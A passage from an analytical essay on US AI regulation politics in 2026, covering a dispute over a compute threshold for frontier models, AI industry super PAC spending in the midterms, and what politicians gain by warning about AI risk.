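The effect of an AI safety law depends heavily on which developers it covers. In October Sacks objected that Anthropic's draft bill treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model and would eventually cover much smaller start-ups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). A rough calculation supports him. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, training at that level takes about 7 million chip-hours and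 costs about $14 million. A well-funded start-up can afford that, and the price is likely to fall. A revenue threshold like New York's would exempt such a start-up.

A bank that makes a custom model by adapting somebody else's for its own staff does very little training itself. The plan would cover the bank only if the law treated it as a developer and also counted the original developer's training. Congress could exclude such businesses with a clear definition, so the problem is a reason to amend the plan but isn't evidence that Amodei designed it to hurt them.

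The people making the charge also have interests. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists make money when start-ups grow, so he has a reason to oppose rules that begin to apply as a start-up grows.

### Money in the midterms

Both sides also used super PACs to try to influence who would write the rules. Super PACs are American political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats before the November 2026 elections.

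The larger network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says the network aims to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

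Brockman's donation makes OpenAI's public position hard to interpret. Brockman and Altman published their proposal for limits on AI in the same week in November that Sacks attacked Amodei. Brockman may have changed his mind, or he may want national limits without a different law in every state. But his donation had a clear political aim, and the proposal has so far required no sacrifice from him.

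The biggest fight was over Bores, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First, which is on the side worried about AI, spent about $15 million supporting him. It was the most expensive House primary of the year. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Because both candidates campaigned on the issue, the result doesn't show whether voters punished or rewarded concern about AI.

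Leading the Future became more cautious after that. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI super PACs changing tactics in response to a backlash in both parties. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* (White, 2026) found that most of the money the AI and cryptocurrency industries spent on competitive races went to losing candidates. In October, Altman admitted that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

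Public First did no better than Leading the Future where the two can be compared directly. In a Florida House race, Public First's Republican arm spent $857,426 on Scott Singer, while Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $259,574 on Jared Moskowitz, who won by five points. Democrats did well across the country that night, so the result is weak evidence about the politics of AI.

### What politicians gain

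A politician who warns about AI can attract attention and donors, and can campaign against an unpopular opponent. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, is the best-known example. In November 2025 he discussed AI's dangers with Geoffrey Hinton before an audience at Georgetown University, and the next month he called for a halt to new data centres. AI suits him as an issue because he has attacked billionaires for decades and a few of them control the technology.

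Sanders is unlikely to be motivated by votes. He won another six-year term in 2024, at 83, and doesn't face voters again until 2030, if he runs at all. He may still enjoy the attention or want to shape his party's future. He also warns about extinction alongside job losses, inequality and electricity prices, so it would be hard to tell which of these warnings his supporters liked.

Other Democrats have concentrated on more familiar problems. Senator Chris Murphy told Curi that his party should campaign against the AI industry's political money and data centres and "go on offense to protect workers and kids". He didn't mention human extinction, which a politician looking for votes had little reason to raise.

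Murphy seems to have judged the voters correctly. In the midterms, they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about the centres with helping Democrats win control of Congress. In South Carolina, two super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, the most the industry spent on any close race. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points.

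Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) also found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had a record of promoting AI. This may not show that voters penalized them for it, because most House Republicans may have had such a record. If 85 percent of those in close races did, we would expect about 13 of 15 losers to have one even if no voter cared. A fairer test would compare Republicans who promoted AI with Republicans in similar districts who did not.

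In Newsweek's ratings, the two parties in Congress differed sharply over data centres but had similar average positions on AI safety. Most candidates had little to attack their opponents with on safety, so the election was a poor test of whether warning about catastrophe wins votes. The Bores race came closest to testing this, but both leading candidates were on the same side of the issue.

Politicians may have more reason to take up AI risk in the new Congress. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, reports that members want strict AI rules, but that the administration prefers light regulation and could veto a bill. A lawmaker can therefore vote for a strict bill and take credit for it with worried voters, and won't be blamed for its effects on the industry if it is vetoed.
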